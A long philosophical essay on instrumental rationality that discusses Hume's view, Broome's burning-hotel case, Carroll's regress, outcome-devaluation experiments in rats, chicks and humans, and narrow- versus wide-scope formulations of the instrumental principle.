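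This psychology suits a mechanist. Mattey points out in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a commentary on the section, that Hume had just argued that motive, circumstance and disposition determine what each person wills. Hume compared a trivial good that arouses a powerful desire to a one-pound weight that lifts a hundred pounds because of where it is placed. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he also defined the will as "nothing but the internal impression we feel" when we knowingly act. On this definition, willing an end involves no commitment that a person could break by neglecting the means.

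### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hume held the view often attributed to him, that practical reason consists entirely in taking means to whatever ends one happens to have. His remark about choosing insufficient means seems to support the attribution. On one version of the view, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, so someone who chose his own total ruin against those desires would be acting unreasonably. Hume denied that such a choice is contrary to reason. On another version, practical reason requires only coherence between ends and means. But when someone chooses means that will not work, Hume finds fault only with the person's belief.

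For this reason Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason. They take him to hold that reason sets standards for belief but not for desire, intention or action, so ignoring the means to one's end is not contrary to reason. Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* uses Hume's texts to argue against the whole empiricist approach to practical principles.

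In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay accepts the sceptical reading but thinks it is to Hume's credit. He knows of no passage where Hume says outright that neglecting the means is not contrary to reason, but he thinks this follows from a later passage of the *Treatise*, where Hume says that volitions and actions cannot be true or false and so cannot conform to reason or conflict with it. Hampton read Hume's remark about preferring one's lesser good as an explicit statement of the view, because she took the "greater good" to be the means to the end one prefers. Finlay objects that this makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can ever fail to take the means. Other philosophers have found the sceptical position so extreme that they doubt Hume meant it. Finlay quotes Nicholas Sturgeon, who respected Hume too much to believe that Hume took his own strict account of reasonableness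 seriously.

Kieran Setiya has also objected to the sceptical reading. One reason to be careful with it is that Hume denied that *reason* condemns a person's passions, but did not deny that something else could. He described "strength of mind", the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, as a virtue. So he could say that a man who wants his hat but is too lazy to fetch a ladder has a weakness of character, even though the man has not reasoned badly. Whether this amounts to a standard of practical reason depends partly on how broadly we use the word "reason".

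Humeans who accept that people are required to take the means to their ends need to explain where the requirement comes from. It seems to apply to people whatever they desire, so no particular desire can be its source. A universal human desire to take the means would not help much, because people might have lacked that desire, and the requirement does not seem to depend on their having it. Finlay points out that rationalists use this against Humeans, arguing that anyone who admits one requirement that does not come from desire has no principled reason to rule out others, including moral ones. Humeans can avoid the problem by denying that the requirement exists, but then they have to explain why it seems so obvious.

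### The error condition and the burning hotel

Fix, in *The Error Condition* (2019), distinguished descriptive principles, which a deviation falsifies, from normative principles, which a deviation merely violates. In Fix's examples, we would conclude that our formula for gravity was wrong if fruit fell faster than it predicts, but we do not conclude that we were wrong about American traffic law if a motorist drives on the left along Route 66. The error condition says that a requirement must be one an agent can violate, and it depends on this distinction.

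*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) begins with the example of a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king wants above all to be obeyed, so he adjusts his commands to what he expects people to do. When the little prince says that he cannot help yawning, the king commands him to yawn. If the king did this perfectly, nobody would disobey him, but his commands would not guide anyone.

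It is less obvious who must be able to make the error, or what kind of error it must be. Fix quotes and discusses three versions of the condition that Lavin (2004) distinguished in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*. The *logical* version requires only that some kind of action would violate the principle if the agent did it. The *weak imperatival* version adds that this agent must be able to do it, for whatever reason. The *strong imperatival* version adds that the agent must be able to do it through a practical error, and not just because of a mistaken belief.

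These versions have different implications for Hume's picture. Suppose that people neglect the means to their ends only when they misjudge those means. A principle requiring them to take the means that are *in fact* necessary would then satisfy the weak imperatival version but not the strong one. But the instrumental principle is about the means that people *believe* to be necessary, so they could not violate it by misjudging the means.

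Lavin rejected the strong version partly because it implies that a perfectly rational being, whose thinking led only to correct actions, could not be subject to any principle. He also argued that it undermines attempts to derive principles from the nature of agency. If the capacity to act were partly a capacity to follow a principle and partly a capacity to violate it, merely being an agent would not commit anyone to following it. Fix thinks that this problem also affects the weak version, and that it comes from assuming that people have the power to violate a principle just as they have the power to comply with it.

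John Broome described a man who seems to make a kind of error that Hume left no room for. The man's hotel is on fire. He intends to live, and he knows that he will escape only if he forms the intention to go through the open window. Instead he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames consume him. He has no false belief about the fire, the window or what will happen to him, but he looks like a clear case of instrumental irrationality. Korsgaard points out that rage, depression, distraction and grief can also keep people from taking means they know are necessary.

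The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this case with a driver who intends to get to Memphis and stays on Interstate 95 North because he wrongly believes it will take him there. His intention to stay on it rests on a false belief, the only thing Hume thought could make it unreasonable, but his attitudes are coherent. So a false belief about the means is neither necessary nor sufficient for instrumental irrationality.

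Broome's case depends on the man *intending* to live, because merely desiring an end does not require anyone to take the means to it, as Wallace observed in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001). In Finlay's example, someone values world peace but believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. This person may despair of world peace but can reasonably go on valuing it. Hume's desires are therefore not quite the right starting point. This is not yet a serious problem for the view that desire and causal knowledge are enough, because an intention might itself be a desire that has become settled enough to guide a person's planning, and such a desire would be part of the person's causal make-up.

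### Can anyone knowingly neglect the means?

One response to the man on the windowsill is that no such man could exist. Finlay argues that anyone who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary already intends the means. He starts from the idea that every intention is an intention to act in some way. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and so is to intend the necessary means. He concludes that these are two partial descriptions of the same intention.

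So far, this shows only that the person intends to take the necessary means, whatever they are, not that he intends the particular action he believes to be necessary. Finlay gives the example of someone who wants to spot a kitten on the floor of a dark room so as not to step on it. He knows that he can see it only by turning on the light, and that doing so will startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, although he knows that he will do both in one action. People can intend an action under one description and not under another, so perhaps he could also intend to take the necessary means without intending to turn on the light.

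Finlay replies that to intend something is to be disposed to keep one's deliberation directed at it as circumstances change. The man does not intend to wake the fish, since he would not look for a louder switch if it turned out to be a heavy sleeper. But as long as he believes that he will see the kitten *by* turning on the light, any effort to do what is necessary will be an effort to turn on the light. If intending is tracking a goal in this way, he cannot intend to do what is necessary without intending to turn on the light.

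If this argument works, the instrumental principle is a truth of logic, and no possible agent could violate it. It would then fail even the most lenient version of the error condition, the logical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee also argued in 2022 that instrumental incoherence is impossible.

Finlay supports his argument by reinterpreting the usual examples. A smoker resolves never to smoke again after a certain moment, but later lights a cigarette. Finlay cannot imagine that the smoker still has this intention as he lights it. More likely, he has given up his end or replaced it with the end of making this cigarette his last. Or he may be deceiving himself, perhaps by thinking that the deadline has not yet passed in the Pacific time zone. Korsgaard describes a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the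 moment comes. Finlay thinks that by then she no longer intends to ride.

The man on the windowsill is an easy case for this treatment because he sings *happily*. Joseph Raz suggested that feelings of conflict, guilt or remorse can show that a person still has an end he is not pursuing, and the singing man has no such feelings. We can stipulate that he still intends to live, but Finlay disputes that this is possible. A guest who wept at the window and cursed himself for not moving would be a more convincing example. But Finlay replies to Raz that people also feel conflict and guilt about things they merely desire, or think they should have willed. If the guest wills to move but terror has locked his muscles, he already wills the means, and his failure is physical.

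Finlay is right that many supposed examples of instrumental irrationality are really changes of mind, but it is harder to accept that all of them must be. If an intention is a disposition to track a goal, then a person could presumably have the disposition without its operating at every moment. Davidson argued similarly, against Churchland's law of action, that someone can have the relevant want and belief but fail to put them together. Finlay concedes something close to this when he discusses intentions that are not currently before a person's mind, since people clearly do neglect the means to these. He suggests that such lapses may be failures of memory, or that the person does not really have the intention at that moment, and he adds that the standard examples are not of this kind anyway. A failure of memory is a good explanation for someone who forgets to stop at the shop, but the weeping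 guest remembers both his end and the window. If we say that he cannot intend to live merely because he does not intend to go through the window, we are ruling out exceptions by definition, as Malcolm would have done by counting every lapse as a countervailing factor.

If Finlay is right, however, desire and causal knowledge are clearly enough. A person's ends and beliefs would settle whether he intends the necessary means, leaving no further question of whether he is coherent. Finlay can still explain much of what people say about rationality. On his view, "ought" always presupposes some end, so relative to the desire for the hat, the man ought to climb the ladder whether or not he knows it is there. Finlay also allows that people act "irrationally" in an everyday sense when a passing impulse defeats their more stable desires, as when a football player commits a foul in a rage and loses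 the game for his team. These claims require only desires, causal facts, and differences in how stable the desires are. But Finlay has to give up the idea that the hotel guest could be failing by the standard of an intention he still has.

### What counts as a misfire?

Other defenders of the causal account can agree that the guest intends to live and is being irrational. On their view, an intention is a state that *normally* leads a person to intend whatever he believes is necessary to carry it out. A disposition can be present without taking effect. A sugar lump coated in wax, for example, is still soluble, though it will not dissolve in water. Similarly, the guest has the disposition, but something has stopped it from working. This reply makes it possible for people to violate the instrumental principle, as the error condition requires, and it still seems to mention only causes.

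The difficulty is in saying what "misfire" means. It can't mean only that something unusual has happened, because a chronic procrastinator may neglect the means to his ends most of the time, and we would not say that he misfires when he occasionally gets down to work. Nor can it mean only that something has interfered with a disposition. Sugar coated in wax is prevented from dissolving, but it has not made a mistake. A man who wears gloves to stop himself biting his nails also interferes with a disposition, and he is acting sensibly.

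Fix distinguishes a *capacity*, such as the power to walk, from a *vulnerability*, such as the liability to explode. Fix holds that only capacities carry a standard for their own exercise, so a person can walk well or badly but cannot explode well or badly. The standard depends on which capacity the person is exercising. Someone who starts with 36 and 18 and writes down 2 has made a mistake if he is adding, but not if he is dividing. Similarly, we can call the guest's inaction a misfire only if we already describe him as pursuing an end, because that description gives us the standard for judging what he does. Fix also uses the distinction to answer Lavin's worry about error by arguing that a person who errs is exercising one capacity imperfectly, not exercising a second capacity to go wrong.

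Philosophers who believe that norms are basic can also explain irrationality as a disposition that fails to operate. *Normativism defended* (Wedgwood 2007) held that having a concept requires a disposition to conform to certain basic requirements of rationality, and that people are irrational when an interfering factor or abnormal condition blocks that disposition. But it also held that the norms of correctness and rationality that apply to an attitude define what that attitude is. So even if the guest's irrationality is a blocked disposition, we do not yet know whether the causal facts explain the standard of rationality or whether the standard helps determine what it is to have an intention.

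A mechanist could try to explain the standard without assuming one. Perhaps evolution favoured the disposition to take means to one's ends because it helped our ancestors to survive, and the guest's disposition fails when it does not do what it was selected to do. But the standard would then depend on the history of the species, which is not part of the guest's own desires, beliefs or causal make-up. Strictly, then, desire and causal knowledge would not be enough for instrumental rationality.

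It seems more promising to look at how the guest would correct himself. If he would scramble through the window as soon as someone shook him, then his sitting there is a mistake by his own standards, and this is a fact about his dispositions. But people also "correct" themselves in the wrong direction. Someone who has resolved to stay sober may, after one drink, come to see the resolution as the mistake. The mechanist must then say which corrections count, and could follow Hume by choosing those the person would make when calm. That is a causal answer, but it implies that a person who calmly and steadily neglected the means to his ends would be making no mistake. A Humean may accept this, but a rationalist will think such a person is the worst case of irrationality.

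So "misfire" contains a norm if it means more than that something unusual or obstructive happened. The norm need not be independent of the guest's physical and mental state, since, as with the woman in the chair, an exact duplicate with the same past and surroundings would be just as irrational. But a defender of the causal account still needs to explain why that state is faulty.

### Lewis Carroll's regress

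Now imagine a guest who has no disposition to take the means to his ends. A puzzle about logic suggests that he could not make up for this by acquiring another desire or belief.

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. He asks Achilles to force him to accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and writes C down as another premise, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z. Achilles then gets him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and writes that down too. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached step 1,001 and the Tortoise expects several million more.

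A and B already entail Z, so the added premises do not make the argument stronger. The Tortoise does not infer Z from the premises he has, and accepting another does not solve this problem, because he still does not draw the inference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical version of the puzzle. Our guest intends to live and believes that he must intend to go through the window, but he does not form that intention. We urge him to adopt the new end of doing what instrumental rationality requires, and he agrees. He now needs to go through the window for two ends, but he does not take the means to the second any more than he did to the first. Believing that he *ought* to take the means will not help him if he does not act on that belief, and neither will a further belief that he ought to act on it.

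Adopting the new end might jolt the guest into moving, but then the end's content would have played no part in getting him out, and a loud bang might have worked as well. This is a problem for attempts to derive the instrumental principle from a universal desire to take the means to one's ends. Even if everyone had such a desire, it would only give them one more end to which they would have to take the means.

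In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, Railton (1997) looked for reasons that do not depend on the ends a person happens to have, and argued from what belief and action themselves involve. He considered a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He thought her question reveals that she is already committed to instrumental rationality, because she wants to know whether complying would serve her ends. He argued that she also cannot treat this commitment as just another end that she could drop at will, because that would start the practical regress.

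According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralph Wedgwood replies that the sceptic can instead regard her instrumental rationality as a capacity that she exercises on her ends, and ask why she should exercise it. She can ask this even though she already has the capacity, just as people who discover that they tend to trust anyone who sounds confident can sensibly wonder whether they should follow that tendency. The sceptic's question might have a good answer, but the regress does not provide one.

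James Dreier drew a more Humean lesson. He pointed out that we cannot give reasons to someone who never moves from ends to means, just as we cannot get the Tortoise to believe a conclusion by giving him premises. Someone must therefore accept instrumental rationality to be open to reasons at all, and Dreier concluded that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. This does not follow, because a guest who could never take means to ends might still have a reason to leave the hotel, even though he could not act on it. His reason might be that his children need him, whether or not he cares about them. Similarly, someone who never draws inferences might still have good evidence for a conclusion.

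Korsgaard used the regress against realists, who hold that it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. If someone asks why she should apply that fact to her own actions, the realist can only cite the further fact that she ought to, and she can ask the same question about that. A realist may answer that she has not understood what "ought" means, since accepting that one ought to do something already means accepting that it calls for action. This seems a fair answer to a demand for justification, but it does not explain how recognising the fact leads a person to climb out of the window. Korsgaard explains it by saying that the commitment to take the means is part of willing the end, so there is no separate fact to apply.

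The regress shows that a person needs something besides more ends and beliefs to get from an end to a means. A causal disposition would fit this description, but this doesn't show that the regress favours the mechanist, because a perverse disposition would also avoid the regress. Suppose that whenever a guest believes something is necessary for one of his ends, he immediately forms the intention *not* to do it. He goes straight from his end and his belief to an intention without waiting for another premise, so the regress gives us no reason to think he is less rational than a guest who heads for the window.

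The regress does not support a norm either, at least if following a norm means accepting a principle and then applying it, because the guest could accept the principle and still not move. A norm that was already part of what it is to intend something would avoid this problem, but a plain causal disposition would too, so we cannot use the regress to decide which of them we need.

A Humean can also reply that if the perverse guest always did the opposite of what his supposed ends required, we would have no grounds for saying that he had those ends. Someone who avoids every exit from a burning building does not seem to intend to get out. Perhaps, then, the ordinary disposition is the right one simply because nobody could have ends without it. This is plausible for someone who always fails, but it is less helpful with Broome's guest, who may have taken suitable means to his ends every day until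 the fire. One lapse would not show that he had never had any ends, so we would still need to know what was wrong with the lapse.

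## Can a creature without concepts take means to its ends?

The guest in Broome's burning hotel can think about what he intends and judge that the window is the only way out. A rat that presses a lever for food can probably do neither, but it seems to press the lever in order to eat. If it does, a creature can take means to its ends without all the conceptual capacities that people use to do so.

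A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce some. Or food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement, as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. Watching the rat will not show which explanation is right, because it will behave the same way in either case as long as the food stays good. To tell them apart, psychologists change how much the rat wants the food and leave everything else as it was.

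### Outcome devaluation in rats

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, until it avoided that food. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered no food. Rats that had learned to avoid the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

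The lever had to deliver nothing, because otherwise a rat could have discovered that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats had learned at separate times that pressing produced certain pellets and that those pellets made them ill. Together, these lessons reduced their pressing, even though pressing had never brought them a pellet that disgusted them. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a change in an outcome's value should directly affect an action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and can use its current evaluation of the outcome in deciding whether to act. Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test *goal-directed*. If the behaviour persists after the outcome has lost its value, they call it a *habit*, meaning a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the response's consequences.

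Adams reported in 1982 that practice can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food pellets had become unpleasant, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats with no aversion, even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

Practice does not always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Psychologists also disagree about why the effect occurs when it does. Dickinson suggested that behaviour is goal-directed when an animal experiences a strong correlation between how fast it responds and how often it gets a reward. But when Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied this correlation, their rats adjusted to devaluation regardless of the correlation they had experienced.

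A physiologist could in principle give a complete account of the nerves and muscles of both the briefly trained rat and the overtrained one. On Malcolm's argument, the two rats would then be alike, because neither account would include a purpose. But only the briefly trained rat's pressing depends on what it will get by pressing. A mechanist can accept this difference, since it is a difference in how the two physical systems work. It is also a good reason to say that only the briefly trained rat presses the lever in order to eat.

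### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

An animal can also want something and appear to take sensible steps to get it without acting on any knowledge of what those steps achieve. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight alley with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick stood ten centimetres from the cup and walked five centimetres towards it, the cup ended up fifteen centimetres away. If the chick walked ten centimetres away from the cup instead, the cup caught up with it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance towards it.

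Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. In half the cases only the cup moved, and in the other half everything the chick could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Chick had to walk away from the food | Chick could walk towards the food |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 35% of trials successful | 99% |
| All visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |

The unsuccessful chicks were motivated. Some chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. In the hardest condition, half the chicks never succeeded four times in a row, even when they started 7.6 centimetres from the food. Yet when Hershberger switched off the apparatus on the last day, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials.

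Hershberger took the results to support William Powers's theory that organisms work by feedback, as a thermostat does. On this view, a chick selects something to approach and automatically moves its legs in whatever way normally makes that thing look larger. The alley reversed the effect of walking, so the same process moved the food away. Other psychologists say that the chicks would have had to overcome a Pavlovian tendency to approach anything associated with food. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson concluded in 1990 that this kind of approach is not intentional, because it does not depend on any belief about what approaching will achieve. On all of these readings, running to its food gets a farmyard chick fed, but that may not be why the chick runs.

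One chick in the hardest condition failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head held high, apparently looking above the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape that hung over the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. This chick might have discovered a means to the food, or the food might simply have reinforced a routine of sidestepping. Hershberger did not test whether the chick would have stopped sidestepping if it had no longer wanted the food.

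The experiment also does not show that chicks know nothing about the effects of their movements. People who cut their own hair in a mirror often move the scissors the wrong way, even though they know that mirrors reverse things. Their knowledge does not control that movement, at least at first, and the same could be true of the chicks.

### Overtraining in humans

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to show that practice turns actions into habits in people, as it seems to in rats. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts.

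In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and another group 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. Students responded 74% less to the signal for that wrist and only 2% less to the signal for the other, and the longer training did not make them significantly less sensitive to the change. In the second experiment, which used unpleasant noises, people with 96 practice trials per signal were no less sensitive than people with four. In the third, people learned to press keys for coins, and it made no difference whether they had seen a signal 32 times or 160 times.

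The last two experiments repeated a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, the only one that had found the effect in humans. People pressed keys to earn snacks for one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the larger experiment, with 64 people, the three-day group had averaged 8,642 presses and the one-day group 1,897, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent.

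De Wit and colleagues cautioned that longer training might still have produced habits, citing a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form one. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had more success in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which took the task out of the laboratory. People used a phone app to search for gold that was worth real money, at a small cost each time. Once a warehouse filled up, any more gold they found that day was worthless. People who had played for ten days cut back less than those who had played for three. However, when the researchers scored how far each person had adapted, the two groups' average scores were almost the same.

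Time pressure also seems to matter. In studies that Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) review in *The evaluation of devaluation*, overtrained people made more habitual errors when they had to respond quickly, but not when they had longer to prepare. Perhaps people do form habits in these experiments and override them when they have time to think.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also identified a weakness in the devaluation test. People who have just eaten their fill of a snack may still want it for later. In some earlier experiments, many people in this position kept pressing for the snack, and researchers concluded that a single day of training had been enough to give them a habit. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food and turned one of the rewards into a loss, 66% of their 107 participants clearly adjusted, and longer training again had no effect.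 Those who adjusted least tended to still like the outcome that was supposed to have lost its value.

So we can count persistence as a habit only if we know the agent has given up the end, which may be as hard to tell as it was with Malcolm's would-be trapeze artist.

### Papineau on inference without sentences

People also work out means they have never tried. In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), David Papineau describes lying in bed and planning a haircut. The barber down the road would want to talk about philosophy, so he had better go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded, so he may as well walk, which means putting on the right shoes now.

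Papineau at first proposed, in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* (2001), that other animals use a means only if they or their ancestors have already reached the same end by it, whereas people can also learn about means by observation. He later illustrated this limitation with a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. If it has only these two dispositions, it will not shake a tree to get something to throw, because it cannot combine the two pieces of information it has.

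Papineau admits in *Human Minds* that the evidence turned out to be less favourable to human uniqueness. In one of Dickinson's experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for dry pellets and to pull a chain for sugar water. When they were later thirsty, they did not at first favour the chain. They began to favour it after drinking sugar water while thirsty, even if they drank it in a different place, and although no rat had ever quenched its thirst by pulling a chain. There is also evidence that some animals learn from observation. Japanese quail that watched another quail peck or step on a treadle copied it only if they had also seen it get food.

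Dickinson thought that his rats must have combined sentence-like representations, one about the chain and one about thirst. Papineau agrees that the rats made an inference but thinks that two dispositions were enough. After their drink, thirst made them want sugar water, and their earlier training had already disposed them to pull the chain when they wanted it. If he is right, the rats made an inference about means without having any concept of a means.

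Papineau's explanation assumes little, but his standard for inference is very easy to meet. He holds that a disposition to do something when hungry represents the fact that doing it leads to food, provided that the animal has the disposition because doing so led to food in the past. The overtrained rat meets this standard when it is hungry, sees the lever, and presses it because pressing used to get it fed. If that counts as a rudimentary practical inference, such inferences cannot distinguish goal-directed action from habit. The standard also appeals to history, as does the evolutionary account of the hotel guest's misfire.

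### Hurley on reasons without general concepts

In *Making Sense of Animals*, Susan Hurley set a more demanding standard, but still argued that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having conceptualised them. What it perceives must explain what it does only in combination with what it intends, rather than leading to a fixed response. Its means are then not tied to its ends, so if one way of getting something fails, it can try another. Most of Hershberger's chicks do badly by this standard, because they went on chasing the cup for days. A better candidate is a rhesus monkey known as 84J, which Camp and Shupe discuss in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*. It was the only one in a troop of about 1,000 that could open coconuts, which it did by carrying them to a concrete dock and tossing them in a distinctive way.

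Philosophers often hold that concepts must be general. On this view, someone who can think that the lever brings food and that rain brings mud must also be able to think that rain brings food, however unlikely it seems. Hurley thought an animal could have reasons without this generality, because it might reason well about means in one setting but not in another.

One of her examples was Sheba, a chimpanzee that Sarah Boysen studied. Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of sweets and always gave her the dish she did not point to. Sheba kept pointing to the fuller dish, and so kept getting less. But Sheba had learned some numerals, and when Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets, Sheba pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. When Boysen went back to using sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the fuller dish.

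With the sweets in view, Sheba behaved much like the chicks. People who know that a second drink will ruin their evening also find it easier to act on that knowledge when there is no bottle in front of them. If we do not conclude that they lack reasons or knowledge, it would be unfair to conclude this about Sheba from her failures alone. A sceptic could say that an animal that really understood the rule would have followed it in both settings, but the same argument would apply to these people.

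### McDowell and Boyle on what reason changes

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), drew the line between people and other animals more sharply. He took the idea of a "space of reasons" from Wilfrid Sellars. We place a thought or action in that space when we ask what justifies it and not just what caused it. McDowell held that only thinkers who can ask whether they have good grounds for their own thinking have conceptual capacities. In his view, other animals are sensitive to their surroundings, but the problems and opportunities they deal with arise from their biological needs.

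In later work McDowell allowed that an animal fleeing from danger responds to something that is in fact a reason to flee. He denied that it responds to the danger *as* a reason, because it cannot step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it ought to. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* draws a similar contrast between agents who care only about getting the outcome and agents who can also care about whether their actions are rational.

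One might object that people seldom step back either, since the woman who leaves to catch her train usually just goes. McDowell answers that she need only be able to step back, and that this ability makes a difference even when she does not use it. Hurley could agree that the woman has an ability that rats lack, but rejected the inference that a rat's reasons for stopping its pressing are not the rat's own.

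Matthew Boyle has tried to explain how an unused ability could make such a difference. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016) he criticised the view that people have the same kinds of perception and desire as other animals, with a separate power of reflection added on top. If the woman's desire to catch the train were the same kind of state as a rat's hunger, her reason could restrain it or let it through, but the desire would still be a force acting on her. It would be hard to explain how that force could give her a reason to go, or why the part of her that reflects and the part that desires should make up a single agent. Boyle compared these problems to Descartes's difficulty in explaining how a mind interacts with a body. He concluded that reason transforms desire, so that people and rats both have desires but in different forms. When a rational agent wants something, she already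 sees it as worth pursuing, and her desire is open to reasons from the start.

The devaluation experiments offer some support for this view. Dickinson's rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would favour the chain. De Wit's students mostly stopped pressing a pedal after someone disconnected the electrodes and told them what this meant, without first having to press and find that nothing followed. This suggests that the students' inclination to press depended on what they took to be a reason for pressing.

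But someone who holds the additive view can explain the same result by saying that language gives an old system a new source of information. Papineau argues that because evolution modifies what is already there, human reasoning about means probably feeds into older ways of controlling behaviour rather than replacing them. The errors people make under time pressure also seem to come from an older system that reflection normally restrains.

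Boyle can accept all of this history. A capacity that evolved by additions could still work differently once reason is part of it, and we call a hurried response an error because the person meant to do something else. His argument is persuasive about a desire that a person has thought about and made into an end, but less so about a trained response that occurs before she can think, which seems to be much the same in her as in a rat.

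### Taking means, reasoning about them, and answering for them

The rats in the 1981 experiment give good grounds for thinking that a creature can take means to its ends without concepts. Their pressing depended on whether they wanted the pellets and on what pressing produced. Ends were defined by intention to distinguish them from wishes, and a rat that works for its food is doing more than wishing for it. This answers the objection that a rat has no ends because it forms no intentions, even though rats probably do not make plans.

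Reasoning about means comes in degrees. If it includes combining two separately learned facts about how to get something, then rats can do it, and Papineau may be right that they need only dispositions. Planning a haircut takes more than that. Papineau compared routes and barbers, rejected one barber because of a drawback that had nothing to do with hair, and worked backwards from reaching Camden Town to putting on his shoes. He could not have done this without thinking of these things as possible ways of getting a haircut, and that requires concepts.

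It is harder to find an animal that violates the instrumental principle. The overtrained rat does not, because it has lost the end and kept up the means, rather than the reverse. Hershberger's chicks do not violate it either. They wanted the food, but nothing in their behaviour suggests they believed they had to walk away from it to reach it, so they were more like the driver who stays on the wrong road to Memphis.

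A violation would be something like a thirsty rat that knew that only pulling the chain would bring sugar water, was free to pull it, and did not. An experimenter who saw such a rat would conclude that it had not learned about the chain or was not thirsty, and it is hard to think of anything else about the rat that could show her to be wrong. If nothing could, the rat fails the error condition, and we have an explanatory pattern but no requirement. The hotel guest is different because he can tell us that he intends to live, see that sitting on the windowsill conflicts with this, and treat the conflict as something to put right. Doing this requires the concepts of an end and a means.

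Hurley's animals also make and correct mistakes, but of a different kind. An animal that tries a second means after the first fails is correcting a failure to reach its end, and it need not have neglected anything it knew to be necessary.

If we call the thirsty rat irrational even though it could never recognise this, we are judging it as we judge a heart that pumps badly, by how such things normally work or what they are for. The instrumental principle is a different kind of standard, since only a creature that can compare its end with its belief can see what the principle requires of it.

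## Is failing to take the means a mistake in belief?

The guest in the burning hotel can see that he is neglecting the means to his end only if he knows what he intends, knows what he believes, and notices that they conflict. This seems like work for the capacities that keep a person's beliefs in order. *Cognitivism* about instrumental rationality is the view that the rational requirements on beliefs explain why it is irrational to neglect the means. If cognitivists are right, a mechanist who can account for belief does not need a separate account of practical reason.

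Hume thought that people who choose the wrong means have a false belief about what causes what. Cognitivists can accept that the guest is right about the fire and the window. They think the trouble is that these beliefs don't fit with his beliefs about himself and what he is going to do.

### The ruler and his rival

Cognitivists first need an exact statement of the requirement they hope to explain. Suppose that a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow and wide versions of the instrumental principle can then be stated exactly:

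- *Narrow scope:* If you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
- *Wide scope:* Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you intend the means.

The ruler meets both conditions of the narrow form, so it requires him to intend to kill his rival. As with the planned robbery, this is hard to accept if people ought to do what rationality requires. The wide form doesn't imply that he ought to intend the murder, because he can also comply by giving up power or by ceasing to believe that the murder is necessary. Michael Bratman's version in *Intention, belief, and instrumental rationality* (2010) holds the beliefs fixed, so the ruler must either intend the murder or give up his end.

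Wallace compares the wide form to a rule of logic. If you believe one thing and believe that a second follows from it, logic does not require you to believe the second. If you had poor grounds for the first, you should give it up instead.

However, the wide form does not entirely avoid the conclusion that someone ought to intend murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a ruler who can change neither his intention to stay in power nor his belief that this requires killing his rival. He can be coherent only by intending to kill his rival. So if he ought to be coherent, and people ought to do whatever is necessary for what they ought to do, he ought to intend the murder. A defender of the wide form can reject the second premise, which the Professor Procrastinate case already made doubtful, or deny that this ruler ought to be coherent.

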